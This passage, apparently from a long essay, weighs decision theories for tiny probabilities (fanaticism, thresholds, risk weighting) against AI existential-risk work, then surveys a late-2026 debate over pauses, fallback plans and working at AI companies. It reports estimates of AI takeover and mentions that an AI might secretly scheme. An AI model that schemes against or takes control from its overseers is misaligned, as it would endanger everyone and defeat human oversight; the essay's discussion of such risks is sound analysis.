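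*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how much depends on such choices. In one of its models, which it describes as extremely naive, 350 people lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, an average of 286 in a million each. But the model also assumes that a tenth of them achieve nine-tenths of the reduction, so the median person lowers the risk by 31 in a million. In another model, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, reaching 20 points at 100,000 people, and one additional person lowers the risk by 49 in a million. If 3,000 people already work in the field, the number in the reprogenetics FAQ, the same formula gives about 6 in a million. Someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled lowers the risk by less than any of these figures.

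Averaging is the right method when the decision covers the whole group. A government or a large donor deciding whether to fund all 10,000 campaigners should compare the full two points with the full cost, and so should 10,000 people who can make a binding agreement. One of Thornley's readers used this to argue that a worry about tiny probabilities must be wrong if it stops people from taking many small actions that would add up to a large one.

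That is a good argument for organizing, but it doesn't let a single volunteer claim credit for a share of what the others will do anyway. A volunteer who adds nothing to a campaign of 10,000 has to consider how many others are reasoning the same way, because the treaty fails if more than 4,000 of them quit.

### Effort that might do harm

All of these figures are based on the assumption that effort helps. Another of Thornley's readers pointed out that the stranger in the alley either makes the coin land heads or does nothing, whereas people working on AI safety may also cause the disaster. The reader thought that most of these people believe some respected projects in the field are making things worse, but disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that the chance of causing doom should be included in the calculation.

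Suppose a person estimates that their work has a five-in-a-million chance of averting catastrophe and a three-in-a-million chance of causing it. The net gain is two in a million, as before. If they have overestimated the chance of averting catastrophe by a factor of two, the work does harm on balance, however high the stakes are.

One of Lewis's readers used a single test for a Pascal's mugging, which was whether an argument for doing something works equally well for doing the opposite. They imagined a prophet who has never been wrong and who says that a country will explode unless every adult stamps the correct foot, without saying which foot is correct. Stamping the wrong one will destroy the country at once. A campaign for the left foot is as likely to kill everyone as to save them, but it would be well worth asking the prophet which foot she meant.

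People working on AI are seldom that ignorant. In a discussion of *Pascal's mugging and abandoning credences*, someone asked whether unpredictable side effects cancel out the whole case for protecting the distant future. The reply was that many claims are more plausible than their opposites, such as the claim that preparing for pandemics reduces the danger rather than increasing it. It is less clear that the treaty campaign would reduce the danger from AI, given Yudkowsky's 2021 warning that public fear might lead officials to build the technology first. MIRI's later turn to public warnings may well be right, but its supporters need evidence about how officials react more than a better estimate of the stakes.

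### If survival itself is the long shot

Critics usually direct the Pascalian objection, that a chance is too tiny to act on however high the stakes, at people who think disaster is unlikely. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* applies it to the gloomiest pessimists as well. If humanity's chance of survival is as tiny as they believe, then hoping to save it starts to look Pascalian too.

Most published estimates are much higher than that. Even the 99.5% chance of death that Yudkowsky gave Kevin Roose leaves a 1 in 200 chance of survival. But his essay on dignity praises projects that double a chance of survival so small that it rounds to 0%. If that chance is 0.001%, it is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the kind of chance he called hopeless to plan a life around in 2013. He could answer that the rounded figures only illustrate how log odds work. He could also say that his earlier advice assumed there would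 be a better route to switch to, and there may no longer be one.

Campaigners could switch to other causes, though. If 10,000 of them double a 0.001% chance of survival, each adds an average of one in a billion, or about eight expected lives among people alive today. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a price of about $5,000 for saving a life through the best health charities, so a $40,000 donation would save as many people, though a pessimist would expect them to live only a few more years. If the campaigners instead raised the chance by two percentage points, matching the average contribution would take $80 million.

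## What formal decision theories say about small chances

Comparisons like these multiply a chance by the number of lives at stake, as someone maximizing expected value would. Many decision theorists think this method goes wrong when chances are small. Whether they are right matters to a hypothetical donor who could create a route with a 3% chance of saving humanity, in a world with no other hope. It also matters to a hypothetical volunteer who could join an existing route and add two in a million to humanity's chances. Either could instead save some lives for certain through a health charity, so one way to compare the theories is to work out how many lives saved for certain would be as good as the chance under each theory.

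In expected value, the donor's chance of saving eight billion people is equivalent to saving 240 million people for certain, and the volunteer's is equivalent to saving 16,000. Hardly anyone could save that many people another way, so by this rule both should work on the route. Critics object to other conclusions that follow from the same reasoning.

### Fanaticism or timidity

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a choice between two ways to give away $2,000. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with it. Research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Someone who maximizes expected value and puts no ceiling on value must fund the research, even if the charity could save a billion people. A large enough finite payoff would lead to the same conclusion. Wilkinson defines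 fanaticism as the view that for any probability above zero and any finite value, some finite payoff is so large that having that chance of it is better than getting the smaller value for certain.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that people can end up as fanatics without relying on expected value. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and gives up only a thousandth of the remaining chance, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

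Someone who accepts every trade is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is very close to being fanatical. Refusing a trade is timid, because it means that at that point no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. The chance of winning falls to 3% after about 3,500 trades and to two in a million after about 13,100, and neither is an obvious place to stop.

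Timidity has odd results even when probabilities are not tiny. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Its organizers change it so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. That is plainly an improvement. They make 1,000 changes of this kind, each time multiplying the usual number saved by ten and lowering the unlucky number by one. In the final raffle, 99 wins in 100 save 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and the other saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this raffle is no better than the original, although every change improved it.

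Recklessness also has uncomfortable implications. It holds that any chance of a large enough finite payoff, however small, is better than any certain finite good. An infinite payoff at the same odds must be better still, and Beckstead and Thomas conclude that, on very weak further assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. This makes fanaticism a poor defense of work on AI risk, because a campaign volunteer who relied on it would have to leave as soon as someone described a less likely scheme with a big enough payoff.

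### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because the alternatives look worse. One argument concerns scale. Suppose someone thinks that 1,000 certain lives are at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people. There are two possibilities:

1. They may still think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people is better than one certain life. If every number of lives is multiplied by 1,000, they must change their minds, although the two options have kept the same proportions.
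2. They may think that even the smallest certain benefit is at least as good as the gamble. Then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one beats even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Another argument for taking small chances of enormous payoffs relies on uncertainty about events nobody can change. Suppose a person wants the whole of history to contain as much value as possible but doesn't know how well life went in ancient Egypt. If they are uncertain enough, saving one life for certain barely raises the chance that history's total value reaches any given level. A small chance of an enormous payoff can raise that chance by more, whichever level they choose. The gamble is then better by stochastic dominance, which ranks one option above another if the first gives at least as good a chance of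 reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

Wilkinson gives a condition for this to happen when the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. For a two-in-a-million gamble against one certain life, the middle half of the possible values for ancient Egypt must span at least a million lives. For a 3% gamble, a span of about 67 lives is enough. People who reject fanaticism may therefore have to take a gamble they would otherwise refuse, only because they are uncertain about ancient Egypt's value.

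Suppose the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and archaeologists could resolve it. Whatever the archaeologists discovered, the person would again think the gamble no better than the certain life. So the person must prefer the gamble today while knowing that any discovery would change their mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Fanatics have trouble with distant events too, which weakens the argument. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, cites a proof that stochastic dominance conflicts with ignoring far-off events if improvements far away can make up for losses nearby. Wilkinson has a stronger case for distrusting the intuition that fanaticism is crazy. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

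### A ceiling on value

People can reject fanaticism and still back both the donor and the volunteer. One way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that each additional life adds a little less than the one before. For example, the value of saving n lives could be n/(n + M), which approaches 1 as n grows and equals 1/2 when n = M.

If M is a billion, the donor's 3% chance is as good as saving about 27 million lives for certain, and the volunteer's chance is as good as saving about 1,800. If M is only a million, the figures fall to about 31,000 lives for the donor and two for the volunteer. The volunteer would then do better to give a modest sum to a good charity, while the donor would still have a strong case for taking the chance.

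A ceiling as low as a million lives is hard to defend, since it would make saving eight billion people barely twice as good as saving a million. *Beyond Existential Risk* presents a much higher ceiling as intuitive. It describes a future with a hundred billion happy, free people alive at any time, and suggests that no better future could justify giving this one up for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of reaching the better one. Someone can share that intuition and still be willing to act on small chances of saving the people alive now.

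However, any ceiling on value can make the past matter in strange ways. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations faked the records of a happy past. If the records are true, the world is already near the ceiling and further improvements add almost nothing. So a policy that helps a few people, and only if the records are false, might rank above one that almost certainly helps everybody.

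### Ignoring chances below a threshold

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714, but there is still no agreed threshold. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen mentions three proposed thresholds, two of them from the 18th-century French scholars Buffon and Condorcet.

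| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Donor's 3% | Volunteer's two in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | Counts | Ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row | Counts | Counts |

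Monton regards the threshold as subjective within reason, so two reasonable people could give the volunteer opposite advice.

Nicholas Smith defends thresholds by arguing that, because human calculation is limited, a rule people can use must allow a margin of error. If they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they may also ignore outcomes with probabilities close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below a certain probability, they may ignore anything below twice that probability, then three times, and eventually everything.

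Monton also argues that people live only once and make too few choices for long shots to average out. Wilkinson answers that many people make such choices, so long shots can average out across the population. This answer helps little with AI, because everyone working on a treaty succeeds or fails together.

A rule that ignores chances below a threshold also depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Kosonen points out that a pandemic that ends humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on January 4, 2055 is extremely unlikely, and so is one in the following hour. Someone who divides disasters this finely can use the rule to ignore all of them, however likely disaster is overall.

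Ignoring chances below a threshold can even lead people to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Kosonen compares two space programs that might extend humanity's future beyond a billion years. One has a 3% chance of extending it to two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The other has a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. They do equally well in every situation but one, where the first achieves five billion years and the second only two. With a threshold just above 2%, the chance of five billion years is ignored for both programs, and the second is chosen because it has the better chance of two billion.

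A more careful version, tail discounting, ignores the very best and very worst results until their combined probability reaches the threshold. The volunteer's work usually counts under this rule because it raises the probability of survival, which is 3% overall. Only someone who put the whole chance of survival below the threshold would ignore the work. But according to Kosonen, tail discounting can lead people to pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues more generally that any precise way of applying a threshold leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

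### One person's chance or everyone's

The version least favorable to the volunteer applies the threshold to the chance of making a difference. Kosonen separates worlds where catastrophe happens whatever a person does, worlds where it doesn't happen whatever they do, and worlds where their action decides it. Someone following this version ignores the last group if it is unlikely enough, and gives to a malaria charity instead. By Kosonen's cautious figures, a $10,000 gift to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe in the next century. Spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's.

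Kosonen objects that if people each ignore the small chance that their own contribution will matter, they can together fail to prevent a disaster. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and many defense stations each have a minute chance of hitting it, at a small cost. If enough of them fire, they will almost certainly destroy it. But if every operator ignores their own minute chance, none will think firing is worth the cost, and everyone will die.

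To avoid this, the operators must consider what all of them can achieve together. The volunteer can then count the campaign's two percentage points, which exceed every threshold in the table. This doesn't justify paying the stranger in Pascal's mugging, because he is lying either to everyone or to no one, so a million people who paid him would have no better chance of the payoff than one person would. But it raises the question of who belongs to the group. If the operators must consider everybody who faces a similar choice, they may have to take into account asteroid defenses on distant planets.

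In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) thinks it is difficult to rule out work on the far future without also ruling out voting, seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seatbelt should be judged as a lifelong habit, so it doesn't commit anyone to large sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds. The volunteer's two-in-a-million chance already covers a whole career, so it can exceed Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold only if other people's efforts are counted too.

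### Weighting chances by risk

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, small chances still count, but cautious people can give them less weight. A person starts with the value of the worst possible result, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If extinction has a value of 0 and survival a value of 1, an option with survival probability p scores r(p). For a cautious person r(p) might be p², so a one-point rise in survival probability adds much more to the score when survival is already likely than when it is unlikely.

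| Rise in survival probability | Rise in p², in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3% to 4% | 0.07 |
| 50% to 51% | 1.01 |
| 95% to 96% | 1.91 |

So a cautious optimist should care more about the remaining danger than expected value implies, and a cautious pessimist should care less. Averaging log odds has the opposite effect at low probabilities, where it exaggerates small gains. Buchak's theory still gives a higher survival probability a higher score, so the weighting doesn't change how someone ranks routes that differ only in that probability. It matters when they compare one of these routes to a more certain way of doing good.

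For the donor, the 3% chance is now worth 0.03² × 8 billion, or 7.2 million certain lives, which is far below 240 million but still enormous. The volunteer's result depends on which probability they weight. If humanity already has a 3% chance and the volunteer raises it by two in a million, its square rises by about 0.12 in a million, worth 960 certain lives. If the volunteer weights only the chance of personally making the difference, the result is (0.000002)² × 8 billion, or about 0.03 of a life.

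Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory still leads to fanaticism unless it also limits how valuable an outcome can be. To justify taking a two-in-a-million chance over a certain alternative, the prize must be 500,000 times as valuable under expected value and 250 billion times as valuable under p² weighting, but a mugger who can promise any prize can promise one that large.

### Wanting to make a difference oneself

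The gap between 960 lives and 0.03 of a life comes from measuring a person's own contribution instead of the state of the world. Many people want to make a difference themselves, and hate the thought of spending 40 years on work that achieves nothing. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this desire, combined with risk aversion, conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to be better.

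Suppose a coin toss will decide whether 100 patients live or die. One drug would save one extra patient either way. Another would reverse which side of the coin saves the 100, and save two extra patients either way. The first drug gives an even chance that 101 or 1 will live, and the second an even chance that 102 or 2 will, so the second is plainly better for the patients. But compared with doing nothing, the first drug certainly saves one life, while the second saves either 102 more or 98 fewer. A doctor who is cautious enough about their own effect would therefore choose the first drug. This choice violates stochastic dominance in the way Greaves and colleagues warn about.

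The same attitude leads individuals to choose safer causes. Suppose a person values the difference they make by the square root of the number of lives they save, so that saving 100 people feels ten times as good as saving one. Given a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000, they choose the certain life, which scores 1 against about 0.32 for the gamble. If 10,000 people each avoid a likely personal failure this way, they save 10,000 lives in total. If they all took the gamble instead, and the outcomes were independent, they would save about 100,000 lives, and almost certainly more than 10,000.

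AI campaigners don't have that near guarantee, since there is a 98% chance that they will achieve nothing even if all 10,000 volunteers campaign. They would still do better by their own cautious standard if they applied it to the group's combined impact instead of each volunteer's own. To a group that valued outcomes by the square root of lives saved, a 2% chance of saving eight billion people would be worth as much as saving 3.2 million for certain. If the 10,000 volunteers each saved one person instead, they would save only 10,000. A volunteer who dreads having made no difference should therefore ask what the whole campaign can achieve, provided the others will take part.

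### If the danger never ends

All these calculations depend on how much survival is worth. Advocates of work on existential risk often count the vast number of people who might live in later centuries, and argue that a high risk makes the work more urgent. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk can undermine the case for this work, because humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next.

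Thorstad's simplest model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that every century brings the same risk r of catastrophe. Kosonen gives the resulting expected value of the future:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries on average if the risk is 20% per century, and about a twentieth of a century if the risk is 95%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is

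fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is to begin with. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether it starts at 1% or 95%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

If the model is right, that defeats the argument from trillions of future lives, but the stakes are still large. Kosonen puts a century at about 14 billion lives, assuming 11 billion people who each live 80 years. A campaign of 10,000 volunteers that raised the chance of survival from 5% to 7% would be worth about 0.021 centuries, or 290 million lives, which is 29,000 per volunteer.

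The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. Thorstad thinks this is probably false, but his critics answer that it doesn't have to be probable. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes Richard Chappell's argument that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

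Chappell's arithmetic is sound. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 95% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. Surviving this century is then worth about 11 centuries on average, instead of 1.05, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. The 1% estimate needs its own evidence, however, because a one-in-a-million chance would add only a thousandth of a century. Another writer quoted in the post reasons, much as Pascal did, from any chance at all of creating infinitely many happy minds. Relying on that argument is fanatical, but Chappell's requires only that 1% is a fair estimate.

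Whether it is fair to expect the risk to fall depends partly on how humanity survives. Aligned superintelligence might protect people from later dangers, which would be a specific reason to expect a fall in risk. A treaty that governments must keep enforcing gives less reason, because any later government could break it. The exception is if the treaty gives people time to achieve something more lasting.

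## How the rules rank a halt, enhancement and work inside AI companies

Throughout November 2026, people who agree that superhuman AI may kill everyone argued in public about whether to campaign against the companies building it or take a job at one. The dispute began on October 31, when Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay criticizing a position he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He says its supporters want AI companies that take alignment seriously to stop even if their rivals carry on. They also want employees of those companies to quit, including those who work on alignment, and any country that takes the danger seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI development without waiting for others. He complains that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

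### Alexander's first choice and his fallback

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last for decades. Researchers could use the time to solve alignment or enhance human intelligence, or governments could strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. His fallback, Plan C, is for careful companies to pause together and use their shared lead for alignment research.

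Plan A needs public awareness, well-informed politicians and technology for checking that countries are keeping a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, with good alignment teams and a firm intention to use up their lead when the time comes. Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for Plan A while staying ready to carry out Plan C. He objects that SURA would throw away Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of Plan A.

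Whether that is a bad trade depends on three numbers. Write a for the chance of a global pause, A for the chance of survival with one, and C for the chance of survival under Plan C. Then

survival probability = a × A + (1 − a) × C

Suppose a is 10%, A is 70% and C is 20%. The total is 7% + 18% = 25%, so nearly three-quarters of humanity's chance comes from the fallback. With these estimates, a wave of resignations that raised the chance of a pause from 10% to 11% would be worthwhile only if it lowered C by less than about 0.56 percentage points, which is under 3% of C. Someone who puts C at 2% would accept a drop of about 0.76 points, more than a third of C. Both people follow the same rule but disagree about how likely a company is to align superintelligence in a hurry.

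### Disagreements about odds

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that the plans compete as much as Alexander thinks. If every careful researcher quit, Plan C would suffer. A few more resignations are a much smaller change, and he is unsure whether they would help or hurt, since a public warning from a departing employee might also frighten the company into taking more care. On balance, he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. He accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but doesn't think this obviously holds for a particular person or group.

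Mowshowitz is also very uncertain about Plan C. He respects people who think alignment under it is nearly hopeless, but he thinks it could also turn out to be difficult and quite doable. That uncertainty supports Alexander's position more than it may seem to. Someone torn evenly between 2% and 38% should put 20% into the formula, and will then be reluctant to give up much of Plan C. The choice of rule matters here, because averaging log odds instead would make them act as if C were about 10%, which pushes them toward SURA for a bad reason.

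In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It offers to work with them later to strengthen the definition. The affected staff move to alignment or product work instead of losing their jobs. If nobody else pauses, the company resumes training.

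An invented example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the chance of survival is 20% if a company uses its three-month lead for Plan C, 17% if it pauses for six weeks and nobody joins, and 50% if others do join. The pause is then worth trying if the chance that others will join is above about 9%. A permanent stop that let careless rivals take the lead would need a much higher chance of others joining.

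Alexander would rather have careful companies promise to pause if the others do. This looks easier to obtain, because no company has to go first. Irving disputes that. Unlike a company that stops a training run, one that made this promise would have to decide whether it was time to pause based on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions and intentions, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

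On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. This suggests that a company can halt a training run without losing much of its lead, but that the halt will only slightly delay dangerous capabilities.

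Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected more from another of Amodei's commitments, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

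Plan C also depends on how much lead the careful companies will have. Amodei estimates that American companies are generally at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when it needs it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead could provide. He wants a national version of Irving's conditional pause, in which the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

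Even a long lead is useless if the company won't give it up. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that companies went on to release more capable models, as they had after their leaders signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023. Anthropic's delay is only modest evidence to the contrary, because waiting six weeks to start a training run is much easier than holding back a nearly superintelligent system for months while a competitor catches up.

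### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano made the month's most prominent call for a pause, and his reasons bear on both of Alexander's plans. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, although he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a 1-in-3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of the companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at close to 50% if the companies take no proactive steps.

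Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving. The American companies could then no longer slow down without falling behind, even if they saw their own models going wrong. The theft would also wipe out the lead that Plan C relies on, so someone who thinks a treaty is hopeless and relies entirely on careful companies also has a reason to want this pause.

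Christiano thinks no single existing approach offers better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, but he hopes AI systems will find a solution while improving themselves, so he isn't a pessimist in the sense used here. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz says the practical upshot is a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Someone who puts the probability of survival at 50% or more can support such a pause.

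In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI startup Mechanize, Nicholas Decker (2026) opposes a pause now because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, partly because an AI that did so would have too few robots to keep itself running. He therefore thinks that pausing this early would waste the careful companies' lead. Most of this objection would disappear if Decker came to share Christiano's 10% estimate for the next year.

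Some disagreements about odds matter less than they seem to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel describes a conversation in which Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. An intelligence explosion here means rapid self-improvement that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan, and that if the plan needs a global treaty, America should stop antagonizing China.

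### A disagreement about the rule

Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes an objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* that would remain even if people agreed about the odds. He reduces Plan C to the thought that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we must build it before the bad guys do. He compares it with an openly domineering statement by an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks the two would have people do the same thing.

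Buterin's argument uses a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. Asymmetric methods of winning a dispute, mainly evidence and logical debate, work better for whoever is right. Violence is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. Building AI quickly is symmetric too, since a reckless company can do it at least as well as a careful one. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and racing fails this test. Suppose four companies each believe they are the most careful and speed up to gain a lead they can later use for safety work. At most one of them is right, their efforts largely cancel out, and all four reach dangerous AI sooner.

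This is a dispute about the rule because a person who maximizes survival probability asks what will happen if they join a company and everyone else behaves as they do now, while Buterin asks what policy everyone in that position should follow. The two questions are more alike if competitors react to what a company does. The blogger Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, suspects that OpenAI would be less intent on having AI improve itself if Anthropic were less intent on it. Anyone who agrees should count Anthropic's effect on OpenAI as part of the harm done by working at Anthropic, even if they reject Buterin's test.

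*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the careful companies. But if people try their hardest for a bargain and fail, he doesn't think they should press the better side to surrender. Likewise, he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't have one country disarm alone. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, so that bad people don't dominate it.

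Pace answers with different cases. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens starts arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

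Pace's cases fit AI better than the war in Ukraine does in one important respect. Ukrainians can live with a Ukrainian victory, but a careful company that builds superintelligence first may kill everyone anyway. However, the Mexican government is strong enough to stop both groups, while Alexander designed Plan C for a world where nobody can stop the race. The Mexican case is therefore a good argument for governments to restrain every AI company, but a weaker one against having a fallback if they refuse. The doomsday company has no government above it, so the answer there depends heavily on how much "slightly" means. Raising the chance of survival from 2% to 3% would be a poor reason to build the device, and raising it to 40% would be a much better one, unless building it is wrong whatever the odds.

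### Whether working at an AI company is wrong

Mowshowitz opens his essay with "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He allows that someone could have a good enough reason to continue, but thinks the burden of proof is on them. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules rather than results), but that racing to superintelligence under present conditions looks evil by a deontologist's standards.

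This is a claim about moral limits, and a better estimate of the odds can't refute it. Companies that race to superintelligence risk the lives of eight billion people who never agreed to it. Most people wouldn't let a surgeon kill one patient to save two others, and someone who thinks this way can refuse to endanger everyone even when the same work has a larger chance of saving them. But someone still has to decide which jobs cross the limit. An engineer who makes models more capable is clearly helping to build the dangerous thing. A researcher who tests those models for deception may be reducing the danger, or may be making the company's products easier to sell. The version of SURA that Alexander describes would require both to quit.

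Amodei defends working at a careful company as a "Race to the Top", in which the company sets an example and market pressure makes others follow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this method, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and drawing others into that race. He thinks its best standards are still woefully inadequate, and that it could set the same example from second place.

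Campaigners for a halt haven't settled how to treat these employees either. On November 19 they protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices over its plan to sell shares to the public, and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, found the event energetic but much too friendly. Some signs carried inside jokes, and one reminded the company of its promise not to push the frontier. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took back the microphone to explain that the demand was about self-improvement, not the company. Tadepalli thinks the protesters were treating Anthropic as an ally to scold, and that the public will not see an emergency in what looks like a quarrel between friends. The protesters' hesitation is understandable, because several of them like the people who work there and would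 probably not call them wicked.

### Whether stopping too much is the greater danger

Most of the dispute takes for granted that a successful pause would be good. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, goes further in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), arguing that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops AI too much, because clumsy rules will mostly slow progress down. Grace also thinks humanity is unlikely to give up AI for a very long time if it is as useful as its supporters say, and compares refusing to stop for fear of that to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. Grace admits that the opposite view seems so strange that this picture may be missing something.

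wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, holds the opposite view. On this account, progress in AI depends on faster chips and on enormous investment, and investors take fright easily. A pause would probably end the investment boom, which would be very hard to restart, and humanity might never build superintelligence at all. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Decker reaches a similar conclusion from the impossibility of proof. Nobody will ever be certain that an AI isn't secretly scheming, so a pause that lasts until alignment is solved would never end. That is a fair warning about how to word a treaty, but a treaty could ask for strong evidence instead of certainty.

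Suppose a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a permanent human future without superintelligence is worth H. Even a pause that never ended would be better than going ahead if

H > 100 × (survival probability without a pause)

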